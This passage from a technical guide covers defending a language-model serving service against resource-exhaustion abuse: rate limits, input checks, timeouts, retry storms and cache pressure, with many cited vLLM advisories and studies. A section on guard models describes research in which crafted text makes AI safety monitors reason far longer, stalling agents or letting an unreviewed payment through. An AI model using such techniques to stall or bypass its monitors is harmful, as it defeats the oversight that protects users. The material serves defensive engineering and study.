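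The aim there was to copy a model, but an attacker could use the same accounts to overload one. At the example service's limit, 20,000 accounts could keep 32,000 slots busy, which would occupy 500 replicas costing $2,000 an hour in total. Free accounts are especially cheap to collect. In *How fraudulent AWS accounts feed a Claude distillation market*, Dekker (2026) found a tool that creates free Amazon accounts in bulk and pools their access to Claude, and sellers offering Claude at six cents on the dollar.

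The most practical response is to tie the limit to something that takes money or time to get. Let's Encrypt (2025), which issues free website security certificates, faced this problem when it launched without requiring even an email address from users. It limited certificates per registered domain, because people have to pay for domains. Google grants its second paid tier once a customer has paid $100 and three days have passed since the first payment. The third tier requires $1,000 and 30 days. Anthropic may start new customers below its standard limits and raise their limits as their accounts build a history.

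The owner of the example service could follow the same approach and give 50 tokens a second only to accounts with a verified payment method. New and free accounts could each get less and also share one larger bucket, which would cap their combined use however many there are. But an attacker who empties the shared bucket locks out every honest free user.

Payment methods can also reveal linked accounts. In one of the three campaigns, Anthropic found identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across accounts. A gateway can apply one shared limit to all accounts that use the same card, although a determined attacker will use many cards.

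### Counters spread over several gateways

A larger service usually runs several gateways. If each of five gateways keeps its own counters, a client that spreads its requests across them gets five times the allowance. In the example, that client would have 250 tokens a second and hold 8 slots on average, so 8 hostile clients, rather than 40, could fill a replica.

The owner could give each gateway a fifth of the allowance, but an honest client whose requests all reach the same gateway would then get only a fifth of its limit. Sending each client to the same gateway every time works better until that gateway fails. Cloudflare partly relies on this, as its network normally sends requests from an address to one data centre, where the servers share their counts. But it counts separately in each data centre by default, so a client with machines in several regions gets a separate allowance in each.

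A shared store of counters gives the most accurate limit. Each gateway has to check and subtract in one indivisible operation, or two gateways can both read that 3,500 tokens are left and both admit a request. The Generic Cell Rate Algorithm, a variant of the token bucket, makes this easier because it stores only the time at which each client's bucket will be full again. In the example, reserving 3,500 tokens makes that time 70 seconds later, and a refund makes it earlier. The gateway refuses any request that would move it more than 280 seconds into the future. Let's Encrypt uses this kind of algorithm with Redis, a fast shared database.

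Each check adds a little delay, and an attack can overload the store. Cloudflare's engineers updated the counts in the background and, once a client had exceeded its limit, let each server cache the block so that it didn't have to check the store again. With this approach, a few extra requests get through before the block starts. That matters little when requests are small, but in the example each extra request could hold a slot for almost two minutes.

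The count of requests in progress also needs an expiry time. Otherwise, if a gateway crashes before it records that a request has ended, the client permanently loses one of its four places. The owner should set the expiry a little above the longest time a request can run.

### When an intruder changed the limits

An incident at Sourcegraph, a maker of programming tools, shows how an attacker can get past a rate limit without at first using many requests or accounts. According to Sourcegraph's *Security update*, an engineer accidentally included an administrator's access token in a code change on 14 July 2023, and the company's automated checks missed it. The token still worked 47 days later, on the morning of 30 August, when someone used it to give a two-day-old account administrator rights.

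The intruder, or someone connected to them, then published a small program that gave people direct access to the language model behind Sourcegraph's coding assistant. Users had to open a free account and ask the intruder to raise that account's rate limit. The program and its instructions drew nearly 2 million views. Sourcegraph noticed a sharp rise in use and removed the intruder's access about six and a half hours after the intruder's account gained administrator rights.

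Sourcegraph also temporarily lowered its free users' rate limits, so the abuse affected legitimate users too. A fixed maximum that administrators can't change from the ordinary control panel would have restricted what the stolen token could do. An alert whenever someone raises a client's limit might have exposed the intruder before the increased usage did.

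## What can be checked before the model runs?

Because the example service's rate limit counts only output tokens, a client could send four prompts of 100,000 tokens each at once. In the small model used earlier, these would fill about 52 gigabytes of KV cache, most of the memory an 80-gigabyte GPU has left after loading the model. A gateway that checks each request on arrival can refuse such prompts using almost no computation.

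The checks should run in order from least to most computation, and each has to finish before the step it protects begins. Serving software often checks part of a request too late or not at all. The developers of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, fixed at least ten such faults in 2025 and 2026. In most of them, a single request could hang or crash the server.

### Sizes and counts

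The gateway can count bytes while a request is still arriving and close the connection once the total passes a limit. The limit has to cover the headers, the lines of technical information before the content. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2021* (2026), an entry in an open database of software faults, describes how a sender without a key could exhaust vLLM's memory with one request that had an oversized header.

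A size limit is little use if the server applies it after storing the data. According to *CVE-2026-55646 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), vLLM read a whole audio upload into memory before comparing it with the 25-megabyte limit. A 10-gigabyte file would have taken up 10 gigabytes of memory before vLLM refused it. Version 0.24.0 fixed this.

Next, the gateway can count the messages, files and prompts in the request, and read how many answers the client wants. These checks take almost no computation, but each item can require a lot. NixOS, a Linux distribution that tracks faults in the software it packages, reports that vLLM accepted an unlimited list of prompts in one request before version 0.26.0 and gave each prompt its own slot. A rate limit on requests would have counted the whole list as one request.

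Clients can request several answers to the same prompt by setting a parameter called n. In April 2026, OSV's *GHSA-3mwp-wvh9-7528* (2026) reported that vLLM set no maximum for it. Corgea's fuller *vLLM* advisory explains that the server copied the request n times before the scheduler, which decides what runs next, could act on it. The copying ran on the same thread that handled every connection, so with a large enough n the server stopped responding to everyone, and its memory use grew by gigabytes a second until the operating system shut it down.

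vLLM fixed the fault in version 0.19.0, and by default it now refuses requests for more than 16,384 answers. That limit prevents the crash, but it's far too high to protect capacity. At the example service's output cap, 16,384 answers would total 57 million tokens and take one replica about eight hours. vLLM's *Security* guide suggests a limit of 64 or 128 for public servers, but even 64 answers would fill all of a replica's slots.

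The example service therefore accepts one prompt and one answer per request. A service that allows more should count every answer against both the client's token allowance and its limit on requests in progress. Optional outputs, such as token probabilities, can also add to the load. *Soumettre #814645*, a fault report submitted to VulDB, describes a test in which another user's time to first token rose from 13 milliseconds to about 18 seconds when the reporter asked for 16 answers with detailed probabilities for each token. This was one person's test on one GPU, but it suggests that a modest number of answers can disrupt a shared server.

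Counting tokens takes more work, because the gateway has to run the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. It can often skip this step for short texts. In most current tokenisers a token covers at least one byte, so a text of 10,000 bytes can't exceed a limit of 10,000 tokens. If the number of bytes is above the token limit, the gateway should count the tokens in the complete prompt, including whatever the application adds.

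Token counting can itself expose a server to attack. OSV's *GHSA-69j4-grxj-j64p* (2025) describes a setting that vLLM used to assemble the prompt without validating the setting first. The flaw also affected the token-counting endpoint, which vLLM leaves open to people without a key even if the owner has set one. A proxy closes this gap if it forwards requests only to the endpoints customers need and applies the checks to all of them.

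### Files that expand

A compressed image can take up far more memory once the server decodes it. The file's header gives the width and height, so the gateway can calculate the number of pixels before the image is decoded. A 12-million-pixel photograph needs 36 megabytes at three bytes a pixel, however small the file is. vLLM's default maximum is about 179 million pixels, which would need more than half a gigabyte. Many server owners could set a much lower limit.

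Images need a minimum size as well. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22773* (2026) reports that a single-pixel image could crash vLLM when it ran a certain family of vision models. The limit on the number of images also has to apply to every way a request can supply them. vLLM normally took 32 frames from a video, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-144* describes a second input format that bypassed this limit, so one request could make the server decode thousands of frames.

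Audio shows most clearly why checking a file's compressed size isn't enough. A 2026 advisory that Corgea reproduces describes how vLLM accepted a 25-megabyte file, just within its limit, that held about 8.7 hours of low-quality sound. Decoding produced 5.7 gigabytes of data. The program then made a second copy in one continuous block, and memory use peaked at 14.9 gigabytes. vLLM had a 30-second limit on clips but applied it after decoding the whole file.

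vLLM now limits decoded audio to 600 seconds and 256 mebibytes (about 268 megabytes). It needs the limit on bytes as well because a file can misstate its own sample rate, which makes the audio look shorter than it is.

### Patterns and schemas for the answer

Many services let a client require that an answer follow a schema, such as a form with named fields, or match a text pattern. The server first compiles the schema or pattern into a set of states that determine which tokens may come next. In some patterns, each extra choice can double the number of states, so 20 choices may need about a million. Because such a pattern can be very short, limits on bytes or tokens won't catch it.

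GitLab's *CVE-2026-55574* (2026) reports that vLLM passed a client's pattern to a compiler with no time limit, so one request could hang a worker, the process that runs the model. One of the two compilers checked for certain forbidden constructions, but not for the number of states. Version 0.24.0 fixed both. A month later, OSV's *CVE-2026-73556* (2026) reported the same fault in another compiler that vLLM supported. The developers had missed it, and fixed it in version 0.26.0.

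An owner can limit a schema's length, depth of nesting and number of alternatives, but it's hard to predict compiling time from these figures. It's safer to compile each schema in a separate process and stop the process if it takes longer than, say, one second. The owner should also limit the memory for storing compiled schemas. GitLab lists an earlier fault in which a stream of short requests, each with a new schema, could fill all of a server's memory. If customers need only a few schemas, the owner can compile them in advance and accept no others.

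### Estimating the cost of a request

Database services faced a similar problem before language model servers did. GraphQL is a language for requesting nested data. A query of a few lines can ask for 100 software projects, 100 contributors to each, and 100 other projects by each contributor, for a total of 100 + 10,000 + 1,000,000 records.

*A Principled Approach to GraphQL Query Cost Analysis* (Cha, Davis and colleagues, 2020) shows how to calculate a query's maximum cost without running it or accessing the database. The method works through the query from the outside in, multiplying the limits on each list and adding up the results. This takes time proportional to the query's length. In a test on 10,000 queries to GitHub and Yelp, the real cost never exceeded the calculated maximum. The maximum holds only if the server never returns more items than the client asked for.

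GitHub already had its own estimator, but it badly underestimated one of the researchers' queries. GitHub accepted the query and ran it until a time limit stopped it, which kept the harm small. GitHub has since fixed the fault.

For a language model, the calculation is simpler:

maximum tokens = input tokens + number of answers × output cap.

The gateway can safely use this maximum to refuse a request, because the server enforces every part of it. But the maximum can be far above what a request really uses. In the example service, a typical answer of 400 tokens has a maximum of 3,500. Calculated maximums for GraphQL queries had the same problem. The learned estimates in *Learning GraphQL Query Costs (Extended Version)* (2021) were closer to the real query cost, but could be too low.

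### Predicting the length of an answer

To train a length predictor, developers collect prompts and the lengths of the model's answers, then fit a program that estimates answer length from the prompt. Some predictors use a smaller language model to process the prompt. Others use the serving model's internal values after it has processed the prompt, which takes less compute but happens too late to protect the server from a long input.

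Yan, Zhong and Li (2026), in *LEAP*, used less computation to predict response length by training a simple formula with 4,097 adjustable numbers on 2,880 requests. Across three models and three collections of prompts, its average error was between 63 and 172 tokens, lower than that of the four other predictors whose error they could measure. The rank correlation between predicted and real lengths, which is 1 when the order is perfect and 0 when the two are unrelated, was between 0.78 and 0.96.

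The formula did worse on unfamiliar requests and those with long answers. The correlation fell to 0.50 on non-English requests, though it recovered to 0.82 once the formula could learn from completed answers. For answers over 1,024 tokens, the average error was 279 tokens. The test also capped answers at 2,048 tokens, so it didn't cover the very long answers an attacker would want.

Part of the error in predicting answer length is unavoidable because models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce answers of different lengths. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) makes this point and predicts a range of likely lengths instead of a single number.

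Users can also manipulate a length predictor. *Jumping the Line* (Dai, Shahout and Sharif, 2026) altered requests so that the predicted length fell by up to 83.4%, while the real length changed much less. The altered requests finished up to 1.53 times faster on average because the server ran jobs with shorter predictions first. Sorting predictions into a few broad groups reduced the advantage.

The server can therefore use an estimate to set a provisional token reservation or a place in the queue, because it can correct either later. Suppose the example service reserved 600 tokens instead of 3,500 for a question with a predicted answer of 400. If the answer ran to the cap, the gateway would deduct the extra tokens from the client's allowance afterwards. Each answer can exceed its reservation by at most 2,900 tokens, so a client with four requests in progress could exceed its allowance by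 at most 11,600. But if the gateway used the estimate to refuse requests, it would turn away a customer when the estimate was too high and let an attacker through when it was too low. The server needs the output cap for either use.

### Filters for improbable text

A perplexity filter looks for text that a language model finds improbable. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of ln p),

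where p is the probability the model gave each token, based on those before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Ordinary prose scores low and random characters score high. The owner chooses a threshold, and the filter refuses anything above it.

A filter that runs its own model over the prompt can catch attacks in which a search program has assembled a string of unrelated tokens. It misses a plain request for a very long answer, because the wording is normal. It may also reject legitimate source code, part numbers or text in a language its model handles poorly. The filter should come after the size checks because its model has to process the whole prompt.

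Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, tested readable attack text against a classifier trained to detect malicious instructions. The classifier scored their text below 0.001 and well-known attacks at 1.0. They expect perplexity filters to miss the text too, because it is fluent, but they reported no measurements for those filters.

### Attacks on the guard model

Zhou and colleagues mainly studied guard models, which review what an AI agent is about to do and allow or block it. A guard often reads web pages and files that the agent has collected, so an attacker can reach the guard without contacting the service. They used an automated search to find text that made one open guard model reason for as long as possible, then tested the text on eight guard models with three collections of agent tasks.

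The attack made the guards' reasoning 13 to 63 times longer, in characters, than harmless text of similar length did. Six earlier attacks, tested on one of the guards, lengthened its reasoning by at most 20%. In tests with working agents, the longest single check took more than 12 minutes, 148 times the normal time. When several agents shared one guard, one poisoned document reduced the system's throughput by 23.3%, and agents that had never read the document waited about two minutes.

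A time limit helped only partly. On a test shopping site, an agent completed 5 of 10 tasks normally and 4 under attack. With a 30-second limit and a guard that blocked the action when time ran out, the agent completed 3 tasks, and the guard blocked 34 of 55 actions. When the guard allowed the action after a timeout, the agent completed 6 tasks but submitted a payment that nobody had reviewed. That payment is a more serious result than the difference between 5 and 6 completed tasks, which means little with only ten tasks.

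A screen that runs a model therefore needs its own limits on input, output and time, and its own share of capacity. The owner also has to decide in advance what happens when the screen reaches a limit. Blocking is safer for payments and other actions that are hard to undo, even though it lets an attacker stall that agent. Short verdicts also help. One guard in the study had learned to answer in about 170 tokens, and the researchers could lengthen its answers substantially only by forcing it to continue past its normal end. At the example service's speed, a guard capped at 200 tokens would finish writing within 6.4 seconds.

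### Setting the input limit from logs

Past traffic predicts input length better than answer length. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) found that input lengths generally had few extreme values, while answer lengths varied much more widely in traffic that included reasoning models. The 99th-percentile input length should therefore be fairly stable, unless the service starts accepting a new kind of document.

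The owner can test several limits against a week of logs and compare how many requests each limit would refuse with how much memory it would let an attacker use. The refusal figures in the table are invented. The last column assumes that a replica has 60 gigabytes for its KV cache, enough for about 458,000 tokens in the small model, and that each hostile client has four requests in progress with the longest possible prompts and answers.

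| Input limit (tokens) | Requests refused per 10,000 | Clients refused at least once per 1,000 | Hostile clients that fill a replica's cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100 | 85 | 10 |
| 16,000 | 12 | 11 | 6 |
| 32,000 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The example service sets the limit at 16,000. Halving it would affect 74 more clients in every 1,000, while an attacker would need only four more accounts. Even at 16,000, six clients can fill the cache in a burst, while filling the slots takes 16, so a real service still needs the separate limit on input tokens per minute.

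Refusing a long document hurts the customer more than an ordinary rate limit does. A client that has used up its allowance can wait, but a lawyer with a 60,000-token contract can't submit it whole at any time. The lawyer could split the contract, but would have to repeat the instructions with each part, and the model may miss a clause that depends on another part. The refusal should at least give the limit and the document's token count, so that the client's software doesn't keep resending the document. The owner should also log the size of refused documents for the next review of the limit.

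The example service accepts documents of up to 100,000 tokens from accounts with a verified payment method, but puts them in a separate queue. Each replica processes one of these documents at a time, using at most 13.6 gigabytes of the replica's cache. An attacker who floods this queue can delay other long documents, but the rest of the cache stays available for ordinary requests.

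## When should a running request be cut off?

A request that passes the input checks gets a slot, and so far only the output cap limits how long it can keep it. The example service stops an answer after 3,500 tokens or 120 seconds, whichever comes first. The owner based both limits on the p99 length of ordinary answers, 3,000 tokens, and left some room above it.

### Choosing a limit above the p99

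A limit exactly at the p99 cuts off one legitimate answer in every 100. The effect on customers is larger than this suggests, because most of them make more than one request. In a session of 20 requests, the chance that the limit cuts off at least one answer is

1 − 0.99^20 = 18%.

The calculation assumes that all customers are equally likely to ask for long answers. In practice, some ask for them much more often than others, so the limit would affect fewer sessions than calculated, but some of them repeatedly.

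AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* recommends starting from the share of legitimate requests the owner is willing to lose to timeouts. An owner who accepts 0.1% would set the timeout at the 99.9th-percentile latency. About 2% of 20-request sessions would then lose at least one answer.

The next table compares three output caps for the example service. The shares of answers cut off at 3,500 and 6,000 tokens are invented.

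| Output cap (tokens) | Ordinary answers cut off | Sessions of 20 affected | Longest time writing | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1% | 18% | 96 seconds | 7.5 |
| 3,500 | 0.6% | 11% | 112 seconds | 8.75 |
| 6,000 | 0.1% | 2% | 192 seconds | 15 |

The owner chose 3,500 because customers keep the text written so far and can ask the model to continue. If a cut-off answer were useless to them, 6,000 would be better, even though it gives an attacker almost twice as much.

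A single limit works badly when a service handles very different kinds of request. Suppose 5% of requests ask for reports, and every report takes longer than every chat answer. A limit set at the p99 of all traffic would cut off a fifth of the reports, yet still let an attacker's chat request run as long as a report. Each class of request needs its own limit, based on its own p99. The owner should define the classes by something the gateway can verify, such as the endpoint or account type, because an attacker can make a prompt look like it belongs to any class.

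Estimating the p99 also takes more data than estimating an average, since only one answer in 100 lies above it. Among 1,000 answers, about 10 exceed the true p99, give or take 3, so the measured p99 could be anywhere from the true p98.4 to the true p99.6. With 10,000 answers, the range narrows to between p98.8 and p99.2. With only 100, there is a 37% chance that none exceeds the true p99. Measuring the p99.9 equally well takes ten times as many answers.

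At full load, the example service would collect 10,000 answers in less than ten minutes, but they would cover only the users online at the time. A sample from a full week, with at least 10,000 answers in each class, is safer.

### Why the service needs both a token limit and a clock

At 31.25 tokens a second, a 3,000-token answer takes 96 seconds, and a 2-second wait in the queue brings the p99 to 98 seconds. An answer at the 3,500-token cap takes 112 seconds, or 114 with the wait, so a 120-second timeout leaves 6 seconds to spare. As long as the replicas run at normal speed, every long answer reaches the token cap before the timeout.

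The timeout alone wouldn't limit the work, because a replica with few busy slots might generate 100 tokens a second for each request, and a hostile request could then produce 12,000 tokens in 120 seconds. The timeout is still needed alongside the token cap, because a request stuck in a queue or on a stalled machine produces no tokens and never reaches the cap.

A total time limit takes two minutes to notice a fault that a more specific limit can catch in seconds. The example service therefore uses several:

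| Limit on | What it catches | Example service |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the queue | Requests that would start too late to finish | 8 seconds |
| Time to first token | Prompts that take too long to read | 8 seconds, plus reading time |
| Silence between tokens | A stalled worker or a broken connection | 5 seconds |
| Total time | Everything else, including a slow but steady answer | 120 seconds |

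The queue limit is 8 seconds because a request that waits longer can't finish a 112-second answer before the timeout. The example ignores the time spent reading prompts, which a real service would add to both the first-token limit and the total. Tokens normally arrive every 32 milliseconds, so 5 seconds without a token is a clear sign of trouble. A much shorter limit could cut off requests that a server has paused because it ran short of memory and would resume later.

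Developers can easily think a timeout limits a request's total time when it only limits each wait for more data. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, give the example of OpenAI's Python library, which many programs use to call the company's models. The library's default timeout of 600 seconds restarts whenever data arrives, so an answer that keeps arriving slowly never triggers it.

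Very long timeouts can also turn a small fault into an outage. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of its book on running large services, describes a case where 5% of requests hang until they reach a 100-second deadline. They take up so much capacity that about 80% of all requests fail. The same can happen in the example service, which uses 128 of its 256 slots at 10 typical requests a second. If 5% of requests hang, a 120-second timeout raises this to about 182 slots, and the service keeps working. With a 600-second timeout, the hanging requests alone would need 300 slots.

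### Stopping the work on the GPU

A gateway timeout frees the client's connection, but it saves GPU time only if the model server also stops generating. Otherwise the client gets an error while the server keeps generating an answer nobody will read, and the slot stays busy. The output cap limits this waste to 3,500 tokens.

A request often passes through several programs, and each must pass the remaining time to the next. Google calls this deadline propagation. In its example, the first server sets a deadline of 30 seconds and works for 7, so it gives the second server 23. The second works for 4 seconds and gives the third 19. If each program started a new timeout instead, the last one could still be working long after the client had stopped waiting. Google advises checking the remaining time before each new stage. For a model server, the most valuable check comes just before a request leaves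 the queue, because the GPU hasn't started work on it yet.

A client may also disconnect before the deadline, for example by closing a browser tab. The gateway should then pass a cancellation down the same chain. NVIDIA's *Request cancellation* describes two signals for this in the company's serving software: one for the worker to finish early, and one for it to stop at once, typically because the connection has broken.

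Any program in the chain can fail to forward the signal. Zhang and Wang cite a fault report about the same NVIDIA software, in which a worker that read prompts didn't receive cancellations before the first token and kept processing text for clients who had disconnected. Owners should therefore test cancellation on the complete system. A tool described in NVIDIA's *Request cancellation testing* sends full requests and disconnects after a set delay, so the owner can check whether the slots become free.

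### When overload makes honest requests time out

The 120-second timeout is based on replicas writing at normal speed. If each token takes 23% longer, a 3,000-token answer no longer finishes in time. At half speed, the service cuts off every answer longer than about 1,840 tokens, after doing most or all of the work that fits in 120 seconds. A fixed timeout is therefore most likely to cut off honest customers' requests during an attack.

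An attacker can cause this slowdown on purpose with the Fill and Squeeze attack, which exhausts the shared KV cache. In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that attacks that only lengthen answers slowed other users' tokens by about 7%. Fill and Squeeze made the average time per token 1.5 to 4 times as long as under those attacks. A 3,000-token answer would then need at least 144 seconds under Fill and Squeeze.

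Timeouts are also common in serious failures that don't involve an attacker. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) analysed 156 severe incidents on a Microsoft platform over three months. The inference engine, the program that runs the model, caused about 60% of them, and about 40% of those were timeouts, or roughly a quarter of all the incidents.

The remedy is to give running requests more time and admit fewer new ones. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* recommends timeouts that adapt to load. The example service could recalculate its timeout every few seconds as

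longest allowed wait + output cap ÷ current writing speed.

At 25 tokens a second this gives 8 + 140 = 148 seconds. The output cap still limits the tokens in each answer, but a hostile request can now hold its slot for longer, so the timeout needs a ceiling, perhaps 180 seconds. If the replicas become too slow to finish within that limit, the gateway should refuse new requests until they speed up. A customer who is refused after one second can try again later, and the service has wasted almost no computing time. The service can also lower the output cap for new requests while the overload lasts.

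### How retries keep an outage going

Client software often resends a request that has timed out. This helps after a brief network fault, but during an overload it can keep the server from recovering.

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, illustrate this with a server that can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. A fault temporarily cuts its capacity to 600. Requests fail, clients send them again, and the load doubles to 1,400. When the fault ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load stays at 1,400 because requests keep failing and clients keep retrying. Engineers call this a metastable failure, in which a temporary problem overloads the system and the system's own behaviour keeps it overloaded after the problem has gone.

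Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of them. The outages most commonly lasted 4 to 10 hours, and one lasted over three days. Metastable failures are rare. *Analyzing metastable failures* (2025), a paper by employees of a large cloud company, attributes this to ordinary safeguards, which prevent or contain the vast majority of faults. But the failures that do occur have been severe, and they include at least 4 of AWS's 15 major outages in a decade.

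This means a short attack can cause a long outage on a model server. Zhang and Wang tested this with vLLM, one GPU and three open models. They sent requests at 2.7 times the server's capacity for 107 seconds, then returned to 60% of capacity for 12 minutes. Each simulated client gave up after 120 seconds and retried up to three times.

With retries switched off, all three models recovered within those 12 minutes. With retries on and no other control, the server completed none of that period's requests in time, because requests at 60% of capacity, each sent four times, add up to 240% of capacity.

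Even when the server cancelled abandoned requests, it completed only 12% to 38% of the requests that arrived after the surge, and service never returned to normal. In detailed traces of one model, the retries that started typically did so less than half a second before their deadline. The server began processing a prompt, the client gave up, and the next retry went to the back of the queue. Requests that the server later cancelled took up 79% to 85% of its work on prompts.

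The size of the backlog mattered. After a smaller surge, at 1.5 times capacity, the server needed about 54 seconds to clear its queue, well within the 120-second timeout. All three models recovered even though clients retried.

### Limiting and combining retries

Zhang and Wang then tested ways to break the loop. A retry budget refuses retries once they exceed a set share of first attempts, here 10% over the past minute. Coalescing connects a retry to the answer the server is already writing for the same request, so the retry adds no new work. The results below are for the model they tested most. Later requests are those sent two minutes or more after the surge.

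| Control | Did service recover? | Surge requests answered | Later requests answered within 120 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 51–53% | 0% |
| Retry budget | Yes | 51–54% | 78–82% |
| Retry budget and cancellation | Yes | 51–53% | 99% |
| Coalescing | Yes | 100%, nearly half of them late | 83–90% |

A retry budget with cancellation suits a chat service, where a late answer is worth little. Coalescing is better when every request has to succeed. It needs an identifier that stays the same across retries, which OpenAI's library didn't send by default in the test. It also conflicts with immediate cancellation, because a cancelled answer leaves nothing for the retry to join. When the researchers delayed cancellation by 10 seconds, coalescing worked again. On a public service, that delay would let an attacker waste another 10 seconds of slot time with every abandoned request.

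A short queue helps too. When vLLM refused new requests once it held 100, service recovered quickly, but only 41% of the surge requests got an answer. The example service's 8-second queue limit should have a similar effect, because any request that starts has at least 112 seconds left. This would need testing, because in one of Zhang and Wang's set-ups, service didn't recover even though the gateway refused requests that it predicted would miss their deadline.

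As with the token allowance, the gateway should keep counting an abandoned request toward the client's limit of four in progress until the server stops generating the answer.

Well-designed client software makes overload less likely in the first place. AWS and Google recommend the same basic measures:

- Wait longer after each failure, up to a maximum, and stop after a few attempts.
- Add a random amount to each wait, known as jitter, so that clients don't all return at once.
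- Retry in only one program along the chain. If each of three layers makes four attempts, one click can cause 64 requests. AWS calculates a 243-fold increase for five layers with three attempts each.
- Limit retries with a token bucket. Under AWS's *Retry behavior*, its current software applies a retry quota and jitter by default.

*ContinuityBench* (2026) shows what can happen without jitter. When one model provider failed, 100 requests switched to a backup that allowed 15 a minute. The backup rejected most of them, and the rejected requests retried together every two seconds until the backup was unusable.

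The owner can't rely on clients to wait before retrying, because an attacker's software won't. The server has to enforce the retry budget and the queue limit.

### Metastable failure without retries

In *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that a shortage of cache space, like retries, can sustain an overload in servers used by AI agents. An agent resends its whole conversation at every step, and the server caches the earlier part to avoid processing it again. When the server slows down, agents take longer to finish, so more conversations are active at once and they no longer all fit in the cache. The server then has to reprocess old text, which slows it further.

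In one test, the researchers doubled the number of new agent sessions for ten minutes. Over the following hour, the server successfully completed 17 sessions instead of 138, although new ones were arriving at the normal rate. A 33% surge did no lasting damage. In another run, the researchers ended all the sessions left over from a surge, and service returned within two minutes.

Brooker (2021) quotes the argument, from the paper that introduced the term metastable failure, that the feedback loop is the real cause and the trigger is secondary. Blocking an attacker may therefore not be enough. The owner also has to clear the leftover work, usually by refusing much of the incoming traffic for a while. Google warns that the cut may need to be drastic. If a service that normally handles 10,000 requests a second has only a tenth of its servers working, traffic may have to fall to about 1,000 requests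 a second before the rest can recover.

### When hostile requests get into the logs

Owners recalculate the p99 from time to time because customers and models change. If the logs contain hostile requests, the new p99 will be too high, and limits based on it will let an attacker's requests run longer.

This takes little traffic. If the example service averages 10 answers a second, it completes about 6 million a week. A hostile client within its rate limit can get a 3,500-token answer every 70 seconds, or 8,640 a week, so eight such clients account for more than 1% of all answers. Together they hold only about 13 of the 256 slots, which is easy to overlook, but they raise the measured p99 to 3,500 tokens, the current cap.

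If the owner again sets the cap a sixth above the p99, the cap rises to about 4,080. The attacker's answers lengthen to match, and the next review raises the cap to 4,760. After six monthly reviews, the cap would be over 8,800, although honest customers' answers hadn't changed. The burst allowance would grow too, since it has to cover four answers at the cap.

The simplest remedy is for the owner to approve every limit increase by hand, after checking which accounts produced the longest answers. The owner can also calculate a p99 for each client and choose a cap that covers the p99 of, say, 95% of clients. Among 1,000 honest clients, an attacker would then need 53 accounts to control the cap instead of eight. It is better still to calibrate only on accounts with a long payment history, though these could include a stolen account.

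The logs can also understate what honest customers need, because every answer that reached the old cap appears as exactly 3,500 tokens. The owner can learn more by giving a small random sample of trusted accounts a higher cap for a week. Requests that timed out have to stay in the data, since excluding them could also understate what customers need. It's best to measure answer length in tokens and writing speed separately, because a p99 in seconds also rises when the service runs slowly.

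### Reasoning models and long jobs

A cap of 3,500 tokens suits a model that does little hidden reasoning. According to OpenAI, hidden reasoning can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. It recommends that developers initially reserve at least 25,000 tokens for the reasoning and the answer together. Generating that many would take over 13 minutes at the example service's speed. If the output cap is too low, the model may use the whole allowance on reasoning and return no visible text, and the customer still pays for those tokens.

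Since a length limit can't separate honest reasoning from hostile, the owner can lower the default amount of reasoning on the many models that allow it, and put requests that need more in a separate class. If the example service reserved two slots on each of its 4 normal replicas for long jobs, it could complete at least 36 jobs an hour of 25,000 tokens each. An attacker who filled those eight slots would delay other long jobs, but ordinary requests would still have 248 slots.

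Long jobs work better without an open connection. In OpenAI's background mode, the client starts a job, checks on it from time to time and collects the answer when it's ready. A lost connection then does no harm, but the server can no longer use it to detect that the client has gone. Each background job therefore needs a deadline and a way for the client to cancel it. The owner could also stop any job that nobody has checked on for several minutes. An agent's whole run, which may include hundreds of requests, needs a separate limit.

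### A partial answer or an error

When an answer reaches a limit, the service can return what the model has written or report an error. For ordinary prose, the partial answer is usually better. A customer who has 3,500 tokens of a long explanation can read them and ask for the rest. An error discards nearly two minutes of work and may make the client's software retry. OpenAI's library retries twice by default, so one overlong answer could use three times the cap and still fail.

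The server has to mark a cut-off response as incomplete. OpenAI gives such responses a status of "incomplete" and includes the reason, so that a program can tell a length limit from a fault. If the server returns an error instead, it should use a code that means clients should not resend the same request.

Incomplete output is more dangerous when another program acts on it. A truncated data file may fail to load, which is harmless, or load with some records missing. A command cut short could delete more than the user intended. If the output is structured data, code that runs automatically, or instructions to other software, the service should discard the partial output and report an error.

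## What protects other users when every client keeps to its limit?

In the example service, sixteen clients can fill all the slots of one replica, and six can fill its cache, without any of them exceeding a limit. Whether other users notice depends on how the server shares a replica among clients.

### How continuous batching isolates users

Wang and colleagues, who devised the Fill and Squeeze attack, first tested an attack that draws out very long answers and found that it delayed other users only slightly. They ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in vLLM on an NVIDIA L40S GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory, in batches of 16. When between half and three quarters of the requests came from the attack, other users' time to first token rose by only about 3% to 5.7%.

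Continuous batching explains this, because a long answer occupies only one of the 16 slots and the others keep coming free. The researchers estimate that a hostile request adds a delay of at most the time taken to read its prompt divided by the number of slots. If reading takes 100 milliseconds, the delay is about 6 milliseconds, however long the answer becomes. Other users' tokens still arrived slightly more slowly, because the GPU reads the whole cache at every pass and long answers make the cache larger.

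The isolation lasts only while the replica has free slots and memory. It wouldn't protect the example service if long answers filled all 256 slots.

### What changes when the cache is full

By default, vLLM admits waiting requests in order of arrival. If the first one needs more memory than is free, vLLM doesn't admit the requests behind it either, which engineers call head-of-line blocking. Suppose one of the example service's replicas has 1.5 gigabytes of cache left. A 16,000-token prompt at the front of the queue needs 2.1 gigabytes, so it has to wait. The 1,000-token prompts behind it wait too, although 11 of them would fit.

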